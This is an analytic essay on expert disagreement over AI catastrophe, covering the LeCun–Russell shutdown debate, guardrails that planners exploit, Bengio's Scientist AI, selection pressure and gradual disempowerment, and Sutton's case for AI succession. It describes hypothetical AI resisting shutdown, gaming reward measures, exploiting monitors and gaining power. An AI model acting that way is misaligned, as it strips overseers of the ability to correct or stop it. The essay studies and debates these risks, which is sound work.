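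Money could still keep people from changing an opinion they formed for other reasons. Someone who has raised a billion dollars for one approach would stand to lose money by announcing that it is dangerous. Financial interest may also influence changes of mind. Sutskever's growing support for gradual release, for example, would also suit investors who want a product.

Commercial motives are a poor guide to who is right, because companies can benefit from either playing down risks or emphasizing them. The chapter on ethics and safety in AAAI's report describes a suspicion that companies emphasize extreme outcomes to make their work look important and to distract from harms they already cause. It also expresses doubt that a company benefits from telling people its technology will end humanity. In Field's survey, industry respondents were only slightly more inclined than academics to think that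 people overstate catastrophic risks. The sample apparently included just 14 industry respondents, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

People who don't run AI companies also disagree about the risk. Mitchell and Byrnes both work at research institutes, but Mitchell is not worried about extinction and Byrnes expects catastrophe. Nonprofit safety researchers have an incentive too, because their salaries and reputations depend on there being a problem to solve. That incentive cannot explain why Byrnes expects the problem to come from brain-like AI when most of his colleagues study language models.

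### Temperament and habits of thought

Field suspects that some people are calm because they do not know the arguments. In the survey, 63% of respondents knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Those who knew the thesis better were somewhat less likely to say that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, and people who dismiss the risks may have less reason to read about them. Respondents also read one of four short texts about AI, which changed their opinions little if at all. Ignorance is even less likely to explain why LeCun and Sutton are calm, since they have argued with worried colleagues for years.

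Rosenberg and colleagues found deeper differences in how their two groups reasoned. The unconcerned participants started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned ones started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the superforecasters tended to distrust. A reader who commented on the results explained this without appealing to temperament, arguing that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why this time will be different, which takes more steps than saying it has never happened before.

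Personality may play a part. The unconcerned participants spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned ones, and met more of their deadlines. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the unconcerned group may be more conscientious, while some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience. Nobody in the study tested either idea. Peers also had an influence, since both groups thought that learning whether their peers had changed their minds would be highly informative.

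AI's history may have made researchers cautious about predictions. The field went through several "winters," when funding and respect dried up after researchers had promised too much. According to AAAI's ethics chapter, researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future and left the subject to outsiders such as philosophers. LeCun's comparison with jet engines fits that habit.

Sutton does not fit this pattern, because his case for succession is itself a theoretical argument with several steps. Many people who worry about AI share his forecast and disagree with him only about whether the result could be good. None of these surveys included a question about whether it would be bad for humans to lose the leading role. Field came closest with a statement that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about, and 57% of respondents agreed. Respondents' answers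 had little to do with how dangerous they thought AI would be.

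## Whether hard-wired objectives would keep capable AI under control

In 2019, three years before LeCun published his design, Stuart Russell challenged him on whether hard-wired objectives would keep a capable AI under control. The question can't be settled by surveying how many researchers are as unworried as LeCun.

### The coffee robot and its brakes

The argument began on Facebook, where LeCun had posted "Don't Fear the Terminator," an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued, as LeCun still does, that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. A commenter objected that LeCun had never dealt with instrumental convergence. For example, an AI told to make money on the stock market would resist being shut down because it cannot trade while it is off. Russell, Zador and Yoshua Bengio joined in, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell,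 Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves their comments.

Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions and collects rewards. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human may switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches the agent off with probability p, leaving the human alone gives an expected reward of 1 − p, while pressing the button gives 1. The best policy is therefore to press it, however small p is. Russell gave the agent no hatred or survival instinct, so the example is a reply to LeCun's point that machines need not want to dominate.

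LeCun replied that Russell's robot would have no interest in survival once it had delivered the coffee. He said only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, and only someone incompetent would leave out a way to add new safeguards later. He compared the robot to a car without brakes and asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" He also argued that even a brilliant machine is physically vulnerable, as people are to viruses, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones.

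In Russell's model, a brake would be a penalty c for pressing the button. Pressing it then gives 1 − c, and the robot leaves the human alone whenever c is larger than p. LeCun is right that this extra term solves the problem as Russell stated it, but it covers only one button. A robot that could also lock the kitchen door or talk the human out of intervening would need a penalty for each of these, or a single penalty that covers every way of preventing a shutdown, including those nobody thought of. Zador unintentionally gave another example when he argued that killing people would rarely be the best plan, since an all-powerful robot could just put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he also wanted to avoid a robot nobody could switch off.

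They also disagreed about Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun mentioned that it had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw the changes as routine corrections. He suggested they could agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and somehow impossible to modify.

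LeCun did not explain what would happen if the machine had a reason to prevent the update. An agent that minimizes one cost will usually do worse by that measure if somebody later gives it a different one, so resisting the update is useful in the same way as pressing the button. His 2022 design makes this objection harder to answer, because neither learning nor outside modification can change the intrinsic cost. Engineers could still change the cost between versions, but each machine already in use would keep its old objectives until somebody withdrew it.

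Russell's proof also has a gap. It shows what is optimal in a model he built to include the dangerous button, but it doesn't show how often real tasks offer such options. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner complained that "confusion hangs thick in the air" because neither side had asked how likely it is that seeking power is optimal. Turner proved theorems on this question but later regretted them. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he says the idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that maximize reward misdirected "thousands of hours" of his work. His regret gives LeCun only limited support, because LeCun's planner does search for the plan with the lowest cost.

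Bengio, trying to mediate, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing the alignment problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when humanity's existence was at stake. LeCun thought the debate was too early. He wrote that they were "arguing about the sex of angels" until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine.

### How a machine would recognize kindness

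In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes examines the intrinsic cost, the least detailed part of LeCun's published design. He collects everything in the paper about it and asks what code an engineer would write for it.

Some of the drives are easy to program; for example, an engineer can represent hunger by reading the battery's charge. But a robot driven to avoid hunger has a reason to take control of its power supply if it predicts that people may not recharge it. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives. Byrnes argues that leaving these drives out would not be enough, because curiosity may be essential for learning and because useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, also make power and survival valuable. Treating the robot well would not be enough either, because it could behave like a sociopath,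 who also feels hunger and pain but may repay kindness only as long as doing so is useful.

Safety therefore depends on the drives that are supposed to make the robot kind and obedient, and no simple sensor detects kindness. Byrnes guesses that engineers might get around this by paying people to watch the robot's video and rate each frame from 1 to 10 for signs that nearby humans are feeling joy, that someone is praising the robot, or that someone is in pain. A neural network would learn to predict the ratings, and the engineers would then freeze it and install it in the cost module. The network would be hard-wired in that it could no longer change, but it would also keep any mistakes it had learned.

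A robot could satisfy a hard-wired objective in ways its designers did not intend. If it strapped people into beds and kept them on a heroin drip, they would be delirious with joy, thank it constantly and feel no pain, so a network that scores human well-being might rate the scene as nearly perfect. Similarly, a robot penalized for moving after someone says "stop" could avoid the penalty by obeying, or by working where nobody is close enough to be heard.

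Byrnes identifies two learned parts that can fail. The scoring network has to score scenes unlike those the raters saw, and the critic, which predicts future cost, has to evaluate plans unlike anything the robot has tried. The robot's own search makes both problems worse. Byrnes imagines a robot that finds films of happy people pleasing, starts editing its own, and discovers that certain strange textures raise the score far higher than any real person could. The critic is vulnerable in the same way once a machine can invent new technology, because an exhaustive search will find plans that the critic wrongly rates as wonderful along with plans that really are.

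A reader pointed out that the cost module would read the world model's internal summaries instead of raw video. Byrnes granted that this might make the scoring network more reliable, but people would then have to label summaries they may not understand. The summaries would also change as the world model learned, but the module reading them would have to stay the same.

Bengio raised a related problem in 2019. LeCun had suggested that powerful AI systems could set the objectives of other AI systems, as the discriminator does for the generator in a generative adversarial network. In such a network, the generator makes fake images and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Bengio replied that the method fails if the discriminator stays fixed while the generator keeps improving. LeCun's intrinsic cost is also fixed, and the planner it evaluates may become much more capable.

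Byrnes calls this an open technical problem, and he often argues that kind machines are probably possible because some humans are kind. He objects to leaving the problem until later, because researchers who finished every other part first could publish instructions for building a powerful, selfish machine before anyone knew how to build a friendly one.

### The best reply available to LeCun

LeCun's defenders can point out that his machine makes an explicit plan before it acts. According to *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, people who understood the world model's internal states could see what the machine was about to do and block any plan that led to a catastrophe. For example, they could translate each predicted state into words and have a separate program look for outcomes such as people strapped into beds. This would be much harder with a system that goes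 straight from perception to action. The post also mentions two weaknesses. A powerful agent might learn to predict and avoid the checks, and the boundaries between modules might blur during training, so that some planning happened in parts nobody was monitoring.

LeCun can also propose limiting the tasks machines are given. As he said of the coffee robot, a robot that has finished clearing the table has nothing more to gain from money or influence. This argument is good for short household jobs but weaker for a machine that spends years on cancer research, because it could always benefit from more laboratories.

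LeCun answers that engineers will improve the objectives gradually, as they did with cars and airliners. In a reply quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, he concedes that getting them slightly wrong may hurt some people but thinks it "will not wipe out humanity." He considers it premature to call the problem unsolvable. These are reasonable arguments for building modest machines and learning from them, but they do not show that a guardrail tested on a modest machine will still work when a much stronger planner searches for ways to optimize its objectives.

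### A guardrail that catches 99% of unsafe plans

An example shows why stronger search matters. Suppose a delivery robot considers 10,000 plans and takes the fastest one its guardrail allows. Five hundred of the plans are unsafe, perhaps because they cut through a crowded playground, and each of these is faster than every safe plan. The guardrail rejects 99% of the unsafe plans and none of the safe ones, so five unsafe plans get through and the robot takes one of them.

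About five unsafe plans pass the guardrail, along with all 9,500 safe ones. A tester who sampled the passing plans at random would find about one unsafe plan in every 1,900. But the robot takes the fastest plan, which is unsafe if even one of the 500 unsafe plans passes, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. For this to happen, the robot does not have to deceive anyone or know that the guardrail exists.

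| Change to the example | Probability that the chosen plan is unsafe |
|---|---|
| None | 99.3% |
| A second guardrail that also catches 99% and makes independent mistakes | 4.9% |
| A second guardrail that catches half of what the first one misses | 91.8% |
| One guardrail, but the robot considers only 100 plans, drawn at random | 4.9% |
| Two independent guardrails, but the robot considers 1,000,000 plans | 99.3% |

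A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are independent, but two networks trained on similar data will often miss the same things. Limiting how many plans the robot considers helps just as much, though the robot may then overlook a better safe plan. A more powerful planner can cancel the benefit of the second check by considering more plans.

The result also depends on the other assumptions. If only 10 of the unsafe plans were faster than the fastest safe one, the robot would choose an unsafe plan about 9.6% of the time. The guardrail's mistakes might also come in clusters. If it failed completely on one day in a hundred and worked perfectly on the others, it would still catch 99% of unsafe plans on average, but the robot would choose an unsafe one on only 1% of days. However, LeCun's planner adds the guardrail's cost to the total it minimizes. Unlike the robot in the example, it would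 therefore favor plans whose harm the guardrail underestimates, even when they were no faster.

A single guardrail would have to catch about 99.998% of unsafe plans to reduce the risk in the original example to under 1%. *Safety Implications* uses the engineers' rule of thumb that each additional nine of reliability costs ten times as much. By that rule, this guardrail would cost about 500 times as much as the one in the original example.

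### Planners that find their models' mistakes

Planners have done something similar with learned world models. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-authored, reports tests of gradient-based planning. This method adjusts actions step by step, and LeCun's 2022 design also uses it. On a maze task, the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking while the actual distance in the simulator did not. The planner had moved into situations where the world model was wrong.

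Agrawal and colleagues tried two remedies. Training the model further on the planner's own attempts, corrected by the simulator, did not improve gradient-based planning. Training the model on examples altered in whichever direction most increased its errors worked much better. With this training, the planner matched or beat the cross-entropy method on six simulated tasks in a tenth of the time.

The cross-entropy method tries many random plans, keeps the best, and generates new ones that resemble them. In the maze it had almost no gap between prediction and reality, which suggested that it was robust to a model's errors. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found that it is not always robust. In their Wall task, which required getting through a door between two rooms, the planner tried 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and repeated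 this 30 times. The researchers carried out the current plan in the simulator after every round.

The plan's success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. By round 30, the planner had replaced working plans with failing ones on 52% of the problems it had solved.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planning method. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The models in those seven included LeWM, which LeCun helped develop. In the other six combinations, the final plan failed on at most 8% of such problems.

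The world models' outputs gave almost no sign that a plan would fail. On Wall, the predicted cost was barely better than chance at separating the plans that failed from those that worked. For all but one of the failing plans, the predicted final state also looked as realistic as a real frame. LeCun's guardrails judge predicted states, so if a model predicts that the robot will end up safely in the next room, an accurate guardrail will approve the plan even if the robot will hit the wall.

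These planners failed at simple tasks in simulation and harmed no one. The worst case came from an ordinary error in the Wall training data, where the recorded positions showed the agent moving only half as far as it moved in the images. The model learned both versions and still passed the usual accuracy test, and the planner exploited the contradiction. After Tian and colleagues retrained the model with corrected positions, 82% of its final plans succeeded.

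They also found a remedy that did not require anyone to discover the error. A small separate network estimates the total action needed to get from one predicted state to the next, and the planner penalizes a plan if its actions differ from this estimate. The check raised success on Wall from 39% to 76%, more than stopping the search early (56%) or penalizing plans for which several models made different predictions (61%). When the researchers doubled the length of the search, success with the check fell to 65% on Wall but rose slightly on a task with a robot arm. The check is good evidence for LeCun's view that engineers can repair such faults, although more search can still make a repair less effective.

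LeCun's design also replans after every few steps. The ordinary planner succeeded 88% of the time on the Wall task when given shorter searches and a second attempt. Replanning works when the robot can still try again after its first mistake.

### Silver and Sutton's adjustable rewards

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect agents to acquire superhuman abilities mostly by learning from the results of their actions. They would base the agents' rewards on measurements of the world and let those rewards change. An agent that helps someone get fitter, for example, might earn reward based on the person's heart rate, sleep and step count. A neural network would combine the measurements, and the person's feedback would adjust the combination over time.

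Silver and Sutton admit in the essay that this could be risky. Agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that do not think like humans may be harder to understand. But they see three safety advantages. An agent that learns from experience can notice that it is upsetting people and change its behavior. People can correct a bad reward step by step, so an agent told to make paperclips would get a better goal before it used up the planet. And experiments in the physical world take time, which slows self-improvement.

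Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful future AI will have more in common with MuZero, a 2019 game-playing program that learned by trial and error, than with language models. But he "strenuously" disagrees that anyone knows how to make such an AI follow commands or care about people. He notes that an AI rewarded for positive feedback could get more of it by forcing people to give it, or by exploiting how its makers measure it.

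Penalizing an agent for human distress has the same problem, because the agent can avoid the penalty by no longer doing what upsets people, by hiding it, or by keeping them from complaining. The paperclip correction works if people notice the trouble in time and the agent does not interfere. If people can adjust the reward, the agent has a reason to influence how they adjust it. LeCun's fixed cost avoids this but keeps any error its makers built in.

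Designers who base rewards on real-world measurements can still choose the wrong thing to measure. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, an agent rewarded for getting someone to walk more, as a means to health, might urge them to keep going on an injured knee. The slowness of physical experiments is the most convincing of Silver and Sutton's three advantages, but it too has limits, since Sutton himself expects digital minds to send out copies that learn different things at the same time.

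### Bengio's predictor without goals

Bengio has become much more worried since he mediated in 2019. He now leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit that wants to build AI with no goals of its own. The World Economic Forum (2026) quotes him comparing the training of today's AI to raising a cute baby tiger without knowing whether it will grow up friendly or dangerous. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" was unacceptable.

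In February 2026, Bengio argued at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, according to a reply by LeCun reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). Bengio wanted AI modeled on an idealized human scientist, and he warned that goals could give a system dangerous drives. LeCun answered, "I completely disagree with the whole premise." He thought no system could do anything useful without an objective. They agreed that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but LeCun's reason was that the models have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He recommended the "exact opposite," his own objective-driven AI.

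Bengio calls his alternative Scientist AI. Its central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true, given some context. Before training, a program would label most text as something somebody said, and keep a separate form for facts, such as proven theorems and direct measurements, and for hypotheses about the world. If many people in the training data write that the Earth is flat, the Predictor has to explain why they write it, and the best explanation may be that they share a false belief. A user could then ask what shape the Earth is, rather than what a person would probably say about it.

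Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how to train the Predictor to estimate the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining initial assumptions with all the evidence. The training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. For example, a weather model trained this way is not rewarded if its rain forecast makes people stay home. The Predictor can forecast what ambitious or deceitful people will do, but it has no stake in the outcome.

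The Predictor can also act as a guardrail. It estimates the probability of harm if the system released an answer or took an action, and the probability of harm if it did nothing. The system withholds the answer or action if the log-odds of the first exceed those of the second by more than a threshold. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), so raising the chance of harm from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7. Bengio had been working on this kind of run-time check since at least *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024).

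Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, which would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few possible Predictors do this and that nothing in the training favors those few. The proof depends on that rarity, which they argue for but do not measure. It does not cover misuse, or honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Such mistakes matter because an honest guardrail can wrongly approve a few unsafe plans, and a planner can still find them.

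Bengio recognizes this problem. He told 80,000 Hours that a smart agent trained separately from its guardrail could find the guardrail's errors, much as people jailbreak language models, and that a completely adversarial contest is "hopeless." He wants the guardrail to give a confidence level with each answer, so that the system can reject a plan when confidence is low. If this flagged 99% of the guardrail's mistakes, it would work like the second independent check in the delivery example and reduce the risk from 99.3% to 4.9%. He also proposes training the agent and the guardrail as one network, so that the agent does not learn to seek out plans on which the guardrail is unreliable.

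Once an agent is added to Bengio's Predictor, the two designs look more alike than LeCun's reply suggests. Bengio would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal, then choose actions accordingly, much as LeCun's planner would compare predicted costs. Both men want people to supply the goals explicitly. They also use the word "objective" differently. Bengio's Predictor is trained with the objective of matching the evidence, but it is not supposed to prefer one future over another. LeCun is right that a useful agent needs such a preference, and Bengio's agent would have one.

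LeCun and Bengio still differ over how much to trust a written guardrail. LeCun wants engineers to define harm through many cost terms and improve them with experience. Bengio thinks no formula can define harm in human affairs, so he wants the system to consider several interpretations and hold back when they conflict. Bengio deals more directly with the danger that a planner will exploit its guardrail. But his paper gives only requirements for the program that would label the training text, and he still has to show, starting with small models, that honesty does not reduce capability. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* doubts that the method would work and predicts that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as AI agents.

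Neither design would stop someone who wanted an unrestrained AI. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a person who wanted AI to replace humanity could simply remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself.

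## Whether succession to AI is inevitable and should be welcomed

Bengio worried that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity might remove a guardrail. Sutton expects succession to happen whatever anyone wants, and he thinks people should welcome it. Either claim could be wrong without the other being wrong. A treaty that kept superintelligence from ever existing would refute his forecast. Good evidence that the successors would be cruel would not refute it, but few people would go on welcoming them.

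### Whether stopping takes a world government

Sutton's first premise, that no government or consensus unites humanity, is true. He seems to rely on it when he says that researchers will not stop at human-level AI. But the lack of unity makes further development inevitable only if stopping requires a world government, and countries have held back from some technologies without one.

After Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, dozens of countries outlawed the cloning of human babies. The United Nations adopted only a nonbinding declaration, and the United States had no federal ban for decades. Even so, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. Nuclear testing is similar. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A 1996 treaty against all nuclear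 tests never came into force, yet for more than 25 years after India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, North Korea was the only country to do so openly.

Other attempted bans failed. According to *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, the Catholic Church tried in the twelfth century to ban projectile weapons in wars between Christians, and the Hague Convention of 1899 prohibited poison gas. German troops still released chlorine at Ypres 16 years later.

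Superintelligence looks more like poison gas than like human cloning, because a country might gain an advantage from it, while a cloned baby brings its maker little money and no military power. The nuclear powers gave up testing when they already had working bombs, which they kept. The equivalent for AI would be to let each leading company build a superintelligence and then forbid further trials. Violations are also harder to detect in AI, because seismometers can pick up an underground explosion from another continent, while a data center running a forbidden training run looks from the outside like any other busy data center.

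*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries in capping the size of AI training runs and banning some lines of research, while people keep using today's safe applications. This would need the cooperation of two governments and their allies, which is a lot to ask but much less than a world state. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher acknowledged that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that some governments might recklessly go ahead, and cites the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as precedents for verification.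 The biological treaty is a poor precedent because it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program after signing it.

Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If leaders believed this, they would no longer see superintelligence as a prize, and the comparison with poison gas would no longer hold. But LeCun and Sutton don't believe it, so a treaty would require governments to settle the same question that divides the experts. A reply, Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, objects that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Yet countries outlawed cloned babies before there were any, although a baby is easier to define than superintelligence.

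How long a ban could last also depends on what it takes to build and run superintelligence, which is disputed. If Sutton gets the short program and 20-watt agent he hopes for, inspectors who count chips will miss them. But a few governments could hold superintelligence back for a long time if it needs a computer the size of a small town.

If a ban has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has an 82% chance of lasting 20 years, a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. The yearly risk may not stay constant, but the example shows why Sutton's claim that succession will eventually happen is very hard to refute without a date. The claim is also compatible with a ban that works, since Scher and colleagues want to halt development only until it can go on without catastrophic risks. Sutton's premises don't establish whether succession can be delayed,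 which a person deciding what to do this decade needs to know.

### Building minds without understanding them

Sutton's second premise, that researchers will figure out how intelligence works, is less important to the forecast than he suggests, because machines could take over without anyone understanding them. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a trend toward AI systems that people understand less. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero taught itself chess, and nobody could inspect its reasoning in the same way. Hendrycks notes that researchers used to talk about "designing" AIs and now talk about "steering" them.

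Sutton is proud that humanity is moving from minds it can only copy to minds it understands. If companies keep training AI systems without knowing how they work, his forecast could still come true, but he would lose this reason for pride. A company that trained a superintelligence this way would not have made that transition. It would be closer to parents who have a clever child without understanding how the child's mind works.

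### How intelligence might turn into power

Sutton's fourth premise is that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. LeCun has denied this for years. The subtitle of *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) gives his reason: AI never needed to evolve, so it has no survival instinct or impulse to dominate. According to Futurism, he also points out that political, business and military leaders already have staff smarter than they are. He sees no reason for people to feel threatened by leading machines in the same way.

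Patel agrees with part of this. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, he observes that physicists are not running the world, because power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to work together, which a gift for abstract reasoning does not bring. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, and they helped it outcompete other countries and build an empire. Patel similarly expects automated firms to beat everyone else "in normal capitalist ways"; he does not expect a single genius machine to outwit humanity. A reader added that one AI is already a group, because it can copy itself and share what it remembers.

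So LeCun could be right about every individual machine and wrong about the outcome. Hendrycks and Kulveit each describe a way this could happen.

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks evolution will start to shape AI, although it played no part in AI's past. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. None of these requires DNA, and web browsers meet all three. Internet Explorer died out, while Chrome spread so successfully that Microsoft now builds its own browser on the same technology. Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet the conditions too, because companies will adapt them to different jobs, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever sells.

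Hendrycks expects natural selection to favor selfish agents, meaning agents that spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes do better. An agent that a hospital can easily switch off is more likely to disappear than one that runs the hospital's pharmacy, payroll and elevators.

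Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of agents follow the looser rule about the law, and that each generation companies make 10% more copies of each loose agent than of each strict one. After n generations, the ratio of loose agents to strict ones is (1/99) × 1.1ⁿ. Loose agents would make up half the total after about 48 generations and 99% after about 96. Reaching half would take 12 years with a new generation every three months, or seven weeks with a new one every day.

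LeCun's guardrail of submission is vulnerable to this process because even if a careful company installed it, a careless rival could sell agents that ask permission less often. But inspectors could reverse the trend in the example by removing 10% of the loose agents in each generation. The ratio would then shrink by 1% each time (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99), and the loose agents would slowly die out. Selection made dogs friendlier than wolves because people decided which dogs to keep. Hendrycks doubts that buyers will choose so well, partly because an agent that only seems useful will also sell, but he thinks well-designed motives, constraints and institutions could counteract the pressure.

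Hendrycks's argument supports the fourth premise, but it is awkward for Sutton because the decentralized world he wants, with many parties pursuing different goals, supplies the variety and competition that selection needs. Sutton expects cooperation to do well in such a world. Hendrycks grants that cooperation evolves in some conditions, but he cites the biologist John Maynard Smith's observation that evolution reliably produces agents that exploit the generous.

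*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power to AI even without selfish agents. It claims that economies and states treat people fairly well mostly because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and about 60% of output has gone to paying workers for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does all this work better, every company and ministry has a reason to use it, and those that refuse fall behind. People then lose their wages and their ability to strike, and eventually the government no longer needs their goodwill.

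The closest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on oil or other outside income and so depends less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states tend to be less responsive to their citizens. They also explain that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to give everyone an income, could backfire because citizens would then depend entirely on a government that no longer needed them.

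In Kulveit and colleagues' account, every machine may do what its owner asks. LeCun's submission guardrail could work perfectly and give the owners an obedient workforce. Eventually even the owners might follow their machines' advice because they could no longer check it. LeCun's point about machines wanting to dominate therefore doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues' argument, although his worry about concentrated ownership is close to theirs.

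The rentier comparison is inconclusive. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it remained one. Retired people in many countries do no paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, which it says share the assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. People who had just lost their jobs could still vote, and might use their votes to interrupt AI's progress. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies will spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. However, tobacco companies eventually lost much of that fight. Norway's case suggests that countries should strengthen their institutions before the money arrives.

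Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They still propose measuring it and limiting AI's influence, which would be pointless if they thought disempowerment was inevitable. Their work and Hendrycks's make Sutton's fourth premise plausible if people do nothing to prevent disempowerment.

### From forecast to approval

An event can be certain and still be bad, and people can have good reason to delay it or change how it happens. Most people support hospitals, for example, even though everyone will eventually die. Sutton doesn't address this in the summary of his Los Angeles talk, where he writes that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced."

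Hendrycks finds this view alarming. He accuses its supporters of confusing evolution with progress, and says evolution also gave people a harmful appetite for sugar and a tendency toward xenophobia. He quotes Sutton describing superhuman AI as "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad," but if AI is beyond good and bad, it gives people no reason for pride either.

Hendrycks also answers in the cosmic terms Sutton prefers. He argues that slowing AI down might, at the very worst, deprive a future civilization of a few galaxies per year of delay, while a rushed mistake could make it lose everything. Someone who takes the point of view of the universe therefore has a reason to go slowly. Hendrycks is objecting here only to the rush, not to the forecast that AI will succeed humans.

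A better case for Sutton's attitude does not depend on the inevitable being good. According to NUS News, he warned in Singapore that calls for control come from fear and could divide parties that are perfectly able to live together in peace. On this reading, he recommends welcoming AI because doing so would improve the outcome. A frightened country might make enemies of its first independent AIs by treating them as enemies. This could be true of machines that respond to how people treat them. The argument is weaker for Hendrycks's agents, which would spread because they exploit trust, or for a machine whose makers fixed its goals in advance.

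In their 2025 interview, Patel accepted Sutton's forecast of succession to AI, so he objected only to Sutton's attitude toward it. Patel gave the example of future Nazis, and Sutton's reply, that most people have little influence over who holds power anyway, also concerned how to feel about a successor. Patel had also said that AI could gain its power very fast and that people don't fully understand it, but Sutton did not address either point.

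In *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, the fuller record of his conversation with Sutton, Patel compared his proposal to give AI good values to raising children. He said parents should not plan for their son to become president and their daughter to run Intel, but they can reasonably try to ensure that their children behave decently if they ever do hold power. Patel was not troubled by Sutton's question about whether any values are universal, because he thought parents manage without first settling what morality is. Sutton mostly agreed, and added that children will still come up with values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents.

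Sutton's doubt about universal values also weakens his own position. If there are none, no universal standard makes designed minds an advance on living ones, and his four cosmic stages reflect only his own preference. Patel's comparison with raising children has a weakness too, because parents don't have to build a conscience from nothing. A child is born with a human brain and already cares what others think. Sutskever has considered how evolution achieved this and says he doesn't know. Raising AI well is a sensible aim, but nobody has a method for it yet.

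### Whether succession could be voluntary

Sutton's one firm condition is that change should be voluntary. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Kulveit argues that succession could hardly meet this condition. He writes that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery. He cites no survey, but it would be surprising if a majority anywhere wanted the opposite.

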